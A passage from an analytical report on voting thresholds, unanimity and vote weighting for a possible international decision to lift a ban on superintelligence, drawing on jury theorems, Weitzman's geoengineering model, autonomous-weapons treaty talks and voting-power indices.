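| 60% | 10 | 100 (52%) | 13 (65%) |
| 60% | 1,000 | 106 (55%) | 19 (95%) |
| 60% | 1,000,000 | 114 (59%) | not even 20 |
| 55% | 1,000 | 114 (59%) | not even 20 |
| 70% | 1,000 | 101 (52%) | 15 (75%) |

The percentages in the third column are surprisingly low because the strength of the evidence depends on the lead in votes, not on the percentage. Even if a mistaken approval would be a million times worse than a mistaken rejection, 59% of a large and independent electorate is enough to approve. For R = 1,000 and 60% accuracy, yes votes must outnumber no votes by more than 17. That is a modest margin in an assembly of 193, but it requires near-unanimity in a group of 20.

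The formula's threshold also depends only weakly on how bad a mistaken approval would be, which is the number people argue about most. If voters are right 60% of the time, making a mistaken approval a thousand times worse raises the threshold by only eight or nine votes. No threshold is high enough for someone who regards the loss of all future generations as infinitely bad, but for anyone who gives it a finite value, some threshold is high enough, provided there are enough independent voters.

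Even in this favourable setting, a higher threshold reduces mistaken approvals but increases mistaken refusals. With 193 voters and 60% accuracy, a simple majority approves a superintelligence that should not be built about once in 400 votes, and refuses one that should be built equally rarely. If approval requires 106 votes, mistaken approval falls to about one in 50,000, but mistaken refusal rises to about 7%. A two-thirds threshold, or 129 votes, would refuse a superintelligence that should be built about 97% of the time, because only 60% of voters can be expected to recognise that it should be (own calculations). If governments judge only slightly better than chance, a two-thirds rule would almost always lead to refusal.

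Nobody knows how accurate governments would be on such a question. If they do worse than a coin toss, for example because developers have misled most of them in the same way, a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. Some governments would also be more accurate than others. In Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's model, the best rule weights each vote by how informative it is, so a voter who is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time (own calculation). The formula also assumes that voters vote for what they believe, which may not be in their interest under some rules, especially unanimity.

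### Votes that move together

The assumption that votes are independent is the one most likely to fail, because governments follow allies, read the same reports and hear from the same few companies. Suppose the 193 states belong to 20 equal blocs whose members always vote alike. A result of 106 to 87 then comes from about 11 blocs against 9. That lead of two independent judgements multiplies the odds by 1.5^2, or 2.25, whereas a lead of 19 independent votes would multiply them by more than 1,000. For the blocs to provide the same reassurance, 19 of the 20 would have to agree (own calculations).

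The case for a high threshold is stronger when votes move together, because a given majority then provides less evidence. But if superintelligence should be built, twenty independent blocs with 60% accuracy would produce at least 19 yes votes only about once in 1,900 votes (own calculation). Such an assembly has too little information to overturn a strong prior reason for caution, so a 95% threshold would almost always keep the ban in place. Its members would need better evidence for a vote to justify approval.

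When all voters rely on the same evidence, raising the threshold cannot make their verdict more reliable than that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later versions of the jury theorem in which a majority's accuracy approaches a number below certainty, such as the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If all governments rely on one set of safety tests that has a 2% chance of pointing the wrong way, even 193 yes votes raise the odds only 49-fold (98 divided by 2), far short of an R of 1,000. Two independent sets of such tests that agree would raise them 2,401-fold, which is enough (own calculations). Negotiators could therefore gain more by funding a second team of testers, with different methods and a different employer, than by raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters.

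With R = 1,000 and 60% accuracy, the right threshold ranges from 55% to 95%, depending on how many independent judgements the votes contain. Past votes could help estimate that number, but only roughly, because two states that have voted together for years out of shared interest can still judge a technical question separately.

### Weitzman's model of an action one country can take alone

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the economist Weitzman (2015) arrives at a supermajority rule without treating votes as evidence. His example is solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. He cites an estimate that this would cost around eight billion dollars a year, so a medium-sized economy could afford to do it for the whole world. While efforts to cut emissions suffer from free riders, who leave the work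 to others, geoengineering has the problem of what Weitzman calls a free driver, a country that does as much as it likes and imposes the result on everyone.

His model assumes that all citizens of a country prefer the same amount of cooling, that cooling costs nothing to produce, and that other countries can't undo it. A person loses λ for each unit of cooling above the amount they prefer and 1 − λ for each unit below it. The value of λ is the same for everyone, and it is greater than one-half because too much cooling is more dangerous than too little. Without any rules, the country that wants the most cooling sets the amount, and everyone else gets too much.

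The best amount of cooling minimizes total losses. When cooling increases slightly, the people who want more each gain 1 − λ per unit, and everyone else loses λ per unit. If s is the share of people who want more, the increase reduces total losses when s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ, or s > λ. So a vote that requires a share of λ for any increase approves exactly those increases that reduce total losses. By the same reasoning, a decrease needs only a share of 1 − λ. The assembly adjusts the level until neither an increase nor a decrease can pass. It thereby reaches, without any payments between countries, the level they would have chosen if they had fully cooperated.

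For example, suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 units, and too much is three times as bad as too little, so that λ is 3/4. Without rules, the country that wants the most chooses 10. Under a three-quarters rule, four of the five countries (80%) vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three (60%) want to go further, so the assembly stops at 1. Total losses are 4 at that level, compared with 4.75 at the simple-majority result of 2 and 24.75 at 10 (own calculations from Weitzman's formula).

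Weitzman proposes a three-quarters threshold for geoengineering but says he picked it somewhat arbitrarily. A more cautious person might prefer four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds. Ideally, he writes, a convention would settle the ratio well before the technology became a threat, while countries were still unsure which side they would be on. With superintelligence, that opportunity may have passed, at least for the countries that are ahead.

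The main features of the model apply to superintelligence. One actor could impose it on everybody, others might be unable to reverse it, and countries disagree about whether they want it. Weitzman's lower threshold for decreases also supports letting a minority suspend an approval before the first system exists.

Superintelligence currently differs from the model most clearly in its cost. If Miotti is right about how few suppliers it depends on, only a few actors could try to build it. With three actors instead of ten, the 40% chance in the opening example falls to 14% (own calculation). Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make the model fit better but would also increase the danger. Weitzman thinks a vote on geoengineering would be easier to arrange than a deal on emissions because nobody first has to agree who pays for what. But under a ban on superintelligence, countries with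 large AI companies would give up much more than the others, and they could ask for compensation before accepting any voting rule.

It also matters who builds superintelligence, whereas a sunshade cools the planet in the same way whoever puts it up. A government may want nobody to build superintelligence but still want to be first if somebody is going to. It would vote against lifting a ban and might run a secret project as insurance. Once a software project no longer needed a huge data centre, it might be much easier to hide than a sunshade, which takes a fleet of aircraft and changes the temperature of the whole planet.

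The model's measure of losses does not fit extinction. Weitzman's losses grow in proportion to the error, so an assembly that goes slightly too far incurs a small loss and can correct the error at the next vote. A verdict on superintelligence is a yes or a no, and the worst outcome of a yes is extinction, after which no vote is possible. Enforcement is more demanding for the same reason. Weitzman's assembly has an executive arm that penalises countries for breaking its decisions, which might be enough for geoengineering. The cooling from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption lasted only a year or two, so a country that stops spraying under sanctions does limited damage. Sanctions would come too late if a country had already built an uncontrollable system.

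Weitzman calls his proposal naive. He notes that binding international votes have very few precedents and admits that he has no good answer to why countries would accept this limit on their sovereignty. His model is therefore not evidence that governments would agree to a supermajority rule, but it does show how a threshold can follow from a ratio of harms even when everyone has the facts right.

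### When voters disagree about values

The error-cost formula assumes that voters want the same thing and differ only about the facts. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich state explicitly that every member of their committee benefits equally from a right decision and is harmed equally by a wrong one. The world's population does not share interests in this way. Suppose everyone agreed that superintelligence would bring a 5% risk of extinction and a 95% chance of curing most diseases. A person with a terminal illness might vote yes and a healthy parent of small children might vote no, and neither would be mistaken. Their votes would contain no information about safety, so adding them up could not make anyone more confident that approval was right.

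If the whole disagreement were of this kind, the threshold would have to depend on how much each side stands to lose relative to the other, as Weitzman's does. For a yes-or-no question, his arithmetic requires a yes share above r/(r + 1), where r is an opponent's loss from approval divided by a supporter's loss from refusal. The table compares this threshold with the one from the error-cost formula for the same ratios (own calculations for 193 voters of equal size; the middle column assumes 60% accuracy, independent judgements and even odds before the vote).

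| How much worse approval is than refusal, if wrong or unwanted | Yes votes needed if the dispute is about facts | Yes votes needed if it is about values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 98 (51%) | 145 (75%) |
| 10 times | 100 (52%) | 176 (91%) |
| 1,000 times | 106 (55%) | 193 (100%) |

When voters disagree about facts, a small lead among many independent voters is strong evidence, so it can justify approval by making a terrible outcome unlikely. If they disagree about values instead, approval is certain to harm its opponents, and more yes votes don't reduce any opponent's loss. Two people can therefore agree that a mistaken approval would be 1,000 times worse and still disagree about whether 55% is enough or everyone must consent.

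The danger of extinction belongs mostly in the middle column, since supporters would die along with opponents and so also have a strong reason to want an accurate answer. Other objections belong in the right-hand column. Some people would not want to live in a world run by machines even if it were safe, some have religious reasons, and some accept less risk than others. A real vote would mix all of these objections, and the ballots would not show which ones each voter held.

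Economists who study votes on preferences conclude that the best threshold depends on how strongly each side feels. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* credits Rae with showing that simple majority is best when the two sides are symmetric, and argues that the threshold should otherwise follow the distribution of preferences. The economist Kwiek studied a committee that keeps voting until one side has a supermajority. He found that the threshold should be higher the more likely it is that very many members are almost indifferent and a few have strong opinions. His committee can replace the status quo with either of two alternatives, so the result applies only loosely to a vote on a ban. Giving weight to strong feelings supports a high threshold for approving superintelligence if most people are mildly curious about it and a minority is terrified of it, but a low one if most people are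 mildly uneasy and a minority is desperate for new medicines.

Voters who ignore the evidence also change the threshold. Suppose 50 of 193 governments would vote yes whatever the evidence, because they expect money or power from superintelligence. Only the other 143 votes are then evidence about safety. With R = 1,000 and 60% accuracy, at least 81 of those must be yes, which puts the threshold at 131 of 193 votes, or 68%. If 50 governments would always vote no instead, 81 yes votes are enough, and the threshold falls to 42% (own calculations). Supporters of a two-thirds rule could cite the first calculation and opponents the second, but both would need to know in advance which governments could not be persuaded.

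An independent panel that certified safety before the vote would remove part of this problem. The threshold for the vote would then depend on the losses to each side and no longer on the voters' accuracy. The panel's limit on acceptable risk would still be a value judgement, since one voter may find a 1% risk of extinction reckless while another would accept it in exchange for ending most disease.

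## Unanimity and consensus

Weitzman's ratio of harms can raise the threshold for approving superintelligence to 193 votes out of 193. Governments seldom hold votes that require unanimity. When they want everyone's agreement, they usually decide by consensus, which is easier to reach because a member that dislikes a text can let it pass by saying nothing.

### Silence, abstention and the gavel

To adopt a text by consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. Under the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization, only members present at the meeting can object. Some bodies skip the meeting and use a silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a draft that takes effect unless someone objects before a deadline. The UN General Assembly did this for part of 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates at home.

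An abstention blocks a strictly unanimous decision, but the EU's treaties let the Council act unanimously even if some members abstain. Consensus involves no vote, but a reluctant member can join the consensus and put its own reading of the text on record. Turkey did this at the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, it was ready to accept the experts' report on the basis of a stated understanding of part of it.

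The chair has more influence under consensus than in a vote, because the chair has to judge whether a complaint from the floor amounts to a formal objection. That would be a great deal of power for one person to have over superintelligence. If negotiators want every state's agreement before a ban ends, they should require a roll call in which each state must answer yes.

### Consent and compliance

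The usual argument for unanimity and consensus is that no state has to follow a decision it rejected. But this protects only states that prefer the default, and as long as building superintelligence is legal, the default exposes every state to the risk that developers elsewhere create.

A further argument is that states comply better with rules they have accepted. No world police force can make a government close a data centre, so a government is more likely to follow a rule it agreed to than one imposed on it. This effect is smaller than the good record of compliance with consensual agreements suggests, because governments tend to agree to what they were going to do anyway.

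Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, turn the compliance argument into a model. An organisation faces an endless series of proposals for joint action, and each action works only if every member takes part. Some members gain from it and others lose, and nobody knows in advance which side they will be on. If a court could force the losers to take part, the best rule would nearly always be some majority. Without a court, a member that has lost a vote takes part only if

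cost of taking part − benefit ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U.

The left side is what the member saves by refusing. U is the average gain per decision that the member expects from the organisation, which would collapse if the member refused. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the member gives to the next decision relative to the current one. δ is higher if governments are stable and decisions come often. Unanimity doesn't have to meet this condition, because under that rule no member ever acts against its own interest.

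Suppose an organisation has ten members, each with an independent 80% chance of favouring any proposal. Supporters gain 4 from joint action and opponents lose 6. The best threshold is then six votes, which gives each member an average of 2.04 per decision, compared with 0.43 under unanimity. An outvoted member saves 6 by refusing to comply, so it complies only if all future decisions together are worth at least about three average ones to it. If the organisation may not last that long, unanimity is the best rule that members will follow. Raising the threshold from six to nine makes compliance less likely, because an outvoted member still saves 6 by refusing but gives up future decisions worth only 1.23 each on average (own calculations from the model). In general, Maggi and Morelli find that the best rule is either unanimity or the threshold that would be best with enforcement.

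They also find that it can be best to decide sensitive matters by unanimity and technical ones by majority, as the EU does, because members are more tempted to refuse to comply with a decision when the stakes are higher. They assume that all members are alike beforehand, and expect that if some were more powerful, the best rule would give those members a veto. In *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, Caro-Burnett finds that the best rule often gives voting power to only some countries.

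A ban on superintelligence looks like the joint action in this model, since a single state able to build superintelligence can defeat the ban by staying out. The stakes are extreme, and the first state to build it might no longer need anyone's cooperation, so that state would give future decisions little weight. On these assumptions, the model supports requiring unanimity to impose a ban, at least among the states able to build superintelligence.

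A unanimity rule is self-enforcing only when the default leaves every state free to do as it likes, so self-enforcement is not a reason to require unanimity for lifting a ban. If a ban is in force and a single state objects to lifting it, all the others have to obey a result they voted against. Up to 192 states could then be tempted to break the ban, and it would need inspectors and sanctions just as much as a majority decision would.

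### The last vote and its price

If each of 193 states independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, all of them agree 14% of the time (0.99^193). An even chance of unanimity would require a 99.6% chance for each state, and at 95% all of them agree about once in 20,000 attempts. Unanimity is more likely when states vote together. If they formed 20 blocs whose members always voted alike, the 14% would rise to 82% (own calculations). But a single government that belongs to no bloc can still prevent unanimity.

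That government can also sell its consent. Suppose 192 states would each gain 10 from lifting a ban and the last one would lose 1. The others gain 1,920 in total, so the last state could demand 500 and everyone would still be better off. But a state that would gain 10 can pretend to be opposed and demand 500 as well. Once four states do this, their demands total 2,000 and the proposal fails, although nearly everyone wants it. In Maggi and Morelli's model, payments likewise make outvoted members more willing to comply but give supporters a reason to vote no and collect compensation. A state that promised to pay may also refuse afterwards.

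Another drawback of bargaining over whether to impose a ban is that a government hosting developers can gain time for them just by demanding more than anyone will give.

### When voters reason strategically

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a unanimity rule can fail to prevent mistaken approval, even though one doubter can block it. In their model of jury trials, each juror privately sees a piece of evidence that points the right way with a known probability, and then all the jurors vote at once. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted guilty, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. In a jury of twelve whose other members vote according to their evidence, a juror who saw evidence of innocence would then have to weigh it against eleven pieces of evidence for guilt.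 A juror with doubts who wants the right verdict should therefore vote guilty too. But if all jurors reason like this, a guilty vote is no longer a good indication of what evidence the juror saw, and the jury can convict an innocent defendant even though several members had grounds for doubt.

The same model applies to a vote on superintelligence if governments take the place of jurors and a yes vote the place of a guilty vote. Let p be the probability that a government's evidence is right, and σ the probability that a government with unfavourable evidence votes yes anyway. A government then votes yes with probability a = p + (1 − p)σ if superintelligence should be built, and b = (1 − p) + pσ if it should not. With 193 governments, σ settles where those with unfavourable evidence are indifferent between yes and no:

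(a/b)^192 = R × p/(1 − p).

R is again the expected loss from mistaken approval divided by the expected loss from mistaken refusal. Under unanimity, the chance of mistaken approval is b^193 and the chance of mistaken refusal is 1 − a^193. The table compares unanimity with the best threshold for each case, assuming independent evidence, no discussion and no abstentions (own calculations).

| Accuracy | R | Best threshold | Mistaken approval / refusal at that threshold | Mistaken approval / refusal under unanimity |
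|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 97 votes | 0.2% / 0.2% | 30% / 56% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 106 votes | 0.002% / 7% | under one in a billion / over 99.99% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 99 votes | almost zero / almost zero | 0.003% / 67% |

In the first and last rows, unanimity produces more of both mistakes, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued. The middle row is an exception because governments that know little and are very cautious almost never all vote yes. Unanimity does prevent mistaken approvals there, but only by preventing almost all approvals. Someone who thinks governments are poor judges of AI and fears catastrophe above all can reasonably find the argument against unanimity unpersuasive.

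The model also assumes that all jurors weigh the two mistakes alike, that they don't talk before voting, and that a single no vote acquits for good. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) changes the last two assumptions. In most real courts, jurors discuss the case before voting, and a divided jury leads to a mistrial and possibly a new trial. Coughlan finds that with either change, honest voting can again be each juror's best strategy, and that unanimity then does well at avoiding errors. A failed vote to lift a ban is much like a mistrial, because supporters can bring the proposal back.

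People vote as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, at least in a laboratory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people chose between two options that stood for guilt and innocence. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for guilt although their own evidence pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts. Results from such small groups of volunteers are also weak evidence of how foreign ministries would vote, because ministries' votes follow instructions and alliances.

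Discussion before the vote could remove the problem if all governments wanted the same thing. They would pool their evidence, reach the same conclusion and vote alike, so the threshold would hardly matter. But governments that want different things have reasons to hide evidence. Under unanimity, a keen supporter of superintelligence has reason to hide a worrying test result from every other government, because any one of them could block approval. Feddersen, interviewed in Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), doubted that unanimity encourages discussion as much as people had thought.

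A unanimous yes might also be suspicious. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict set the defendant free. If someone may have captured the judges, a unanimous court could be honest or corrupt, but a lone dissenter shows that at least one judge was free to disagree. If all 193 governments approved superintelligence, a developer or a great power might have pressured them. Rejecting every unanimous approval for this reason would be perverse, since a single government could then make an approval valid by voting no. A secret ballot would reduce the pressure more directly, though citizens could no longer see how their government had voted.

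### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia objected on the first day to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Adopting an agenda also required consensus, so a single party could block the debate as well as its outcome, and the conference stopped before noon.

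If the nearly 100 states that wanted binding rules all belong to the convention, they make up over three-quarters of its parties (own calculation). The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for two more years of talks. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". That wording covers both a treaty and a declaration with no legal force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend which it should be. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding instrument was still possible.

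None of the group's last three mandates settles whether its work should lead to a binding agreement. In December 2021, states told the group to work out "possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (recalled in CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). By 2026, after five years of consensus, they had progressed from "possible measures" to an instrument but still had not settled whether it would bind anyone. Vague wording is the easiest way to remove an objection, since each side can sign without changing its view.

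The order of work adds to the pressure. The experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This lets states make concessions early and withdraw them if they get nothing in return, but it also lets any state reopen any paragraph on the last night, when the others are most afraid of leaving without an agreement. For superintelligence, a vague text would be worse than an ordinary compromise, because if two governments read "controllable" differently, one of them may build something that the other believes they had both agreed to forbid.

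Consensus also conceals how much opposition there is. The Straits Times reports that in October 2026, 163 states at the UN voted to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained, including China. The votes in favour were 97% of those cast for or against (own calculation). Russia led the opposition in Geneva, but Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement and did not have to object openly as long as Russia did. The UN vote and the positions in Geneva are not strictly comparable, since the UN has 193 members and a resolution that binds nobody is easy to support.

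The majority had a way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the convention any state can propose negotiations in writing, and that a conference follows if a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. That doesn't mean they would do so without Russia and the United States, and the conference would still have to decide how to adopt a text. Antena 3 reports that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years (a 2003 protocol mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions), and that states negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside it.

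### Overruling an objector and changing the forum

Climate negotiators dealt with a veto more directly in Cancún in 2010. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. On 11 December, Bolivia alone objected to a package that included a goal of keeping global warming below 2 °C and a new fund for poorer countries. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who was chairing the talks, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto over more than 190 others. She had the objection noted and declared the package adopted.

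Bolivia protested that the decision was illegal and threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but never brought a case. Espinosa's ruling worked because Bolivia was the only objector and the package did not require anything from it. A year earlier in Copenhagen, several countries had objected to an accord that the largest emitters had negotiated, and the conference merely took note of it. In Doha in 2012, another chair brought down the gavel before Russia, Belarus and Ukraine could object. The three countries responded the following June by blocking the agenda of one of the convention's working bodies for a whole two-week session, demanding a discussion of how the parties take decisions.

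Peter Woolcott of Australia, who chaired the Arms Trade Treaty conference in New York, had the same choice on 28 March 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Mexico's delegate suggested adopting it anyway, since the UN had no agreed definition of consensus. Russia protested, and Woolcott declared that there was no consensus. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which could decide by vote. It passed on 2 April by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions, and the treaty took effect in December 2014.

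The three objectors delayed the treaty by less than a week, but it binds only the states that join. Russia, China and India, all large buyers or sellers of weapons, abstained, and of the three only China has joined, in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but never ratified it and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. An arms treaty can still do some good without several of the largest traders, since it restrains the others. But if the Assembly adopted a ban on superintelligence over the objection of a leading AI country, the ban would not cover the country where it matters most.

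Supporters of superintelligence could use the same routes to escape a unanimity rule for lifting a ban. A chair could rule that one objection does not block the decision, or a majority could take its proposal to a body more likely to approve it. Negotiators can prevent the first by requiring a recorded yes from every party, and can guard against the second by naming the only body entitled to decide. But they cannot stop a group of states from withdrawing and writing their own treaty.

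## Weighting votes by state, by population, or by both

The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, so when it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, China's abstention counted no more than one from the smallest island state would have. A verdict on superintelligence could use the same rule, or it could weight each state's vote by population. The two rules can produce opposite verdicts. The 97 least populous UN members are a majority of states but have 3.4% of the world's population, while the seven most populous have more than half and could outvote the other 186 if votes were weighted by population (own calculations).

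### Equal states and equal persons

The main model for giving each state an equal vote is the General Assembly, where no country has a veto (Better World Campaign, *UN System, Explained*, 2025). The usual justification is sovereignty. No state is subject to another, so having more people doesn't give a government authority over its neighbours. Sovereignty also matters in practice, because each government would have to enforce a ban on its own territory, and a developer looking for a loophole needs only one country to host a data centre.

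Giving every state an equal vote also protects small peoples. Iceland has about 390,000 inhabitants, or 0.005% of humanity, so if votes were weighted by population, its vote would almost never affect the result. Yet Icelanders could lose their language, legal system and country, and it would be hard to claim that they had consented if they were always outvoted.

The standard objection to giving each state one vote is that it gives people very unequal weight. Tuvalu has fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, so a Tuvaluan counts for about 146,000 times as much as an Indian (own calculation). Schwartzberg (2004) complains that states with under a million people, some paying only 0.001% of the UN budget, have the same vote as China or the United States. In 2023, 37 states had under a million people (own count). According to an article from World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017), the rule gives small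 states a significant voice, but the 65 least populous, with 1% of the world's people, could block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority.

Large states have also had little reason to resist equal votes in the Assembly, because most of its decisions aren't binding. Their acceptance of equal votes there is weak evidence that they would accept them for a binding verdict on superintelligence.

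The argument for weighting votes by population is that every person would live with the result. If superintelligence killed everyone, about 3,700 Indians would die for every Icelander, and if it cured most diseases, the benefits would be divided in roughly the same proportion. It is hard to see why an Indian should count for less because they share a government with more people. The objection is that a few governments would dominate. India and China together have 35.4% of the world's population, enough to block any proposal that needs a two-thirds majority.

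The table gives the limits for each count. The figures are this report's own calculations from the 2023 populations in *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition of the UN Population Division's estimates. The calculations assume that all 193 members vote and that each government casts one undivided vote. The world total includes territories that the UN lists separately, but their populations are not added to any state's.

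| What a proposal needs | Fewest states that can pass it | Smallest share of humanity that can pass it | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of states | 97 | 3.4% | 97 states, with as little as 3.4% of humanity |
| Two-thirds of states | 129 | 8.7% | 65 states, with as little as 0.9% |
| Majority of population | 7 | just over 50% | 7 states |
| Two-thirds of population | 17 | 66.7% | India and China |

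The seven states in the third row are India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Such coalitions are improbable, because the 97 smallest states include Israel, Libya, Norway and Belarus, which seldom agree on anything contentious, and India and China are rivals. But the limits show where a government trying to buy a verdict would spend its money. It would offer aid to many small, poor countries if states had equal votes, and concentrate on a few very large countries if votes were weighted by population.

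### Who casts a population-weighted vote

In most proposals for population weights, each government casts the votes of all its people. If India votes to lift a ban that 40% of Indians want to keep, the count shows all 1.44 billion Indians in favour. That includes the 575 million who are opposed, about as many people as live in the 122 smallest member states combined.

When this happens in several countries at once, a minority of humanity can win. Bare majorities in the seven largest countries make up about 26% of the world's people, and their governments could lift a ban even if everybody else objected. A two-thirds threshold raises the figure only to about 33%. With one vote per state, bare majorities in the 97 smallest countries, or 1.7% of humanity, would be enough (own calculations). American presidential elections have the same weakness because nearly all states cast their electoral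 votes as a bloc. In 2000, Bush won the Electoral College although more people had voted for Gore (Kurz, Maaser and Napel 2012, *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*).

A delegation could split its votes instead. The International Labour Organization has a similar system, in which each country's two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate vote individually. For superintelligence, a country could divide its weight among the parties in its parliament, or according to a national poll. A country of 100 million that was 62% in favour would then add 62 million votes for and 38 million against, a net gain of 24 million, which would be outweighed by a country of 30 million that was entirely opposed.

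Splitting by party works badly if the parties have no position on superintelligence, or if their voters chose them for other reasons. It changes nothing in a country with one legal party. Splitting by opinion requires a poll that other governments trust, and some governments don't permit independent polling.

A worldwide referendum, which nobody has ever held, would count individual votes instead of delegations' votes. National borders would no longer affect the result, and the minority in each country would count for its own side. Compared with weighting by population, a referendum would also shift influence between countries, because children count in a country's population but don't vote. About half of Nigerians are under 18 and far fewer Japanese are, so Nigeria would lose influence to Japan. Low turnout would reduce a country's influence further. Governments would presumably still run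 the polling stations, and one that falsifies its own elections could falsify this one too. If each state had one vote, a government's fraud could affect only one vote in 193, but in a referendum it could produce hundreds of millions of false ballots.

In a democracy, bloc voting usually suppresses the views of the losing side, who had a chance to persuade the others and may win the next election, but under an unelected government it can suppress the views of nearly everyone. Population weights make this worse by giving a ruler more votes for every person who had no say in choosing that ruler. China's government, which doesn't face competitive elections, would hold 17.6% of the votes. One vote per state avoids this but gives a full vote to every unelected ruler of a small country.

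*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) derives the voting weights that maximise the expected satisfaction of all citizens. Each country's weight should equal the number of its people expected to agree with its representative's vote, minus the number expected to disagree. A big country whose dictator votes without regard to the population's wishes therefore gets less weight than a smaller country whose representative follows public opinion. If the big country's people are equally likely to favour either option, the dictator's vote should have zero weight (own inference from the paper's formula).

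A treaty could not easily apply this principle, because somebody would have to grade governments by how well they represent their people, and those with low grades wouldn't sign. The principle also doesn't neatly separate democracies from dictatorships. A government elected for its tax policy that then follows the advice of its largest technology company might represent its voters poorly on superintelligence.

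### Weight and voting power

Voting weights don't show how much influence each voter has. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) recounts that the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose introduced the idea of voting power in 1946, with the UN General Assembly in mind. He defined it as the probability that one voter's vote changes the outcome if all the others vote at random. The American lawyer John Banzhaf independently developed the same measure in 1965, and it is usually called the Banzhaf index.

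Calculating it means listing every combination of yes votes that passes a proposal and identifying the voters in each who could defeat the proposal by switching to no. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51.

| Who votes yes | Total | Who could defeat it by switching |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | only A |

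A appears three times in the last column, while B and C appear once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A 60% of the voting power and B and C 20% each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because A can win with either of them and neither can win without A.

Increasing a country's weight can reduce its power. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, give an example with four countries that hold 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population and use those shares as weights. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the largest country can win with any one partner, and the three others can win together. The smallest country is then as powerful as the second largest. If the weights change to 40, 25, 25 and 10, the largest and smallest countries together hold exactly 50, which is no longer enough to win. The smallest country's power falls from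 16.7% to 8.3%, although its weight has risen from 9 to 10. These percentages are Shapley values, a related index that treats every order in which voters might join a coalition as equally likely.

Such jumps are smaller when there are many voters, but a country's weight and its voting power can still differ. In a population-weighted vote decided by simple majority, India would have nearly 18% of the votes but only about 14% of the voting power (own estimate of the Banzhaf index, using a normal approximation). When China and most other countries vote the same way, India's vote doesn't change the result. Negotiators who want India to have a certain influence therefore have to check its voting power as well as its weight, and recheck the power whenever they change the threshold.

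### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose wanted every citizen in the world to have the same influence, even though governments cast the votes. A citizen influences the result only if their vote decides how their country votes and their country's vote decides what the assembly does.

Take a country with an odd number N of voters, each of whom votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin. One citizen decides the national result only when the other N − 1 split evenly. With five voters, this happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four votes, or 37.5% of the time. For large N, the probability is approximately

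√(2/(πN)).

It falls with the square root of N, so a citizen of a country four times as large has half the chance of deciding the national result, and not a quarter. If β is the country's own voting power in the assembly, the citizen's total influence is

√(2/(πN)) × β.

For citizens of every country to have equal influence on the global result, each country's voting power must be proportional to the square root of its population. If everyone voted, one Icelander would decide the national result in about one of every 780 national votes, and one Indian in about one of every 47,500. India has 3,711 times as many people as Iceland, so it would need 61 times the voting power. If both countries had equal power, an Icelander would have 61 times the influence of an Indian. Power proportional to population would reverse that ratio, because India's greater power would more than offset an Indian's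 smaller chance of deciding the national vote (own calculations).

The square-root rule is thus a compromise between the two simpler rules. The table shows three countries' shares of the assembly's votes (own calculations from the same population data).

| | One state, one vote | Square root of population | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
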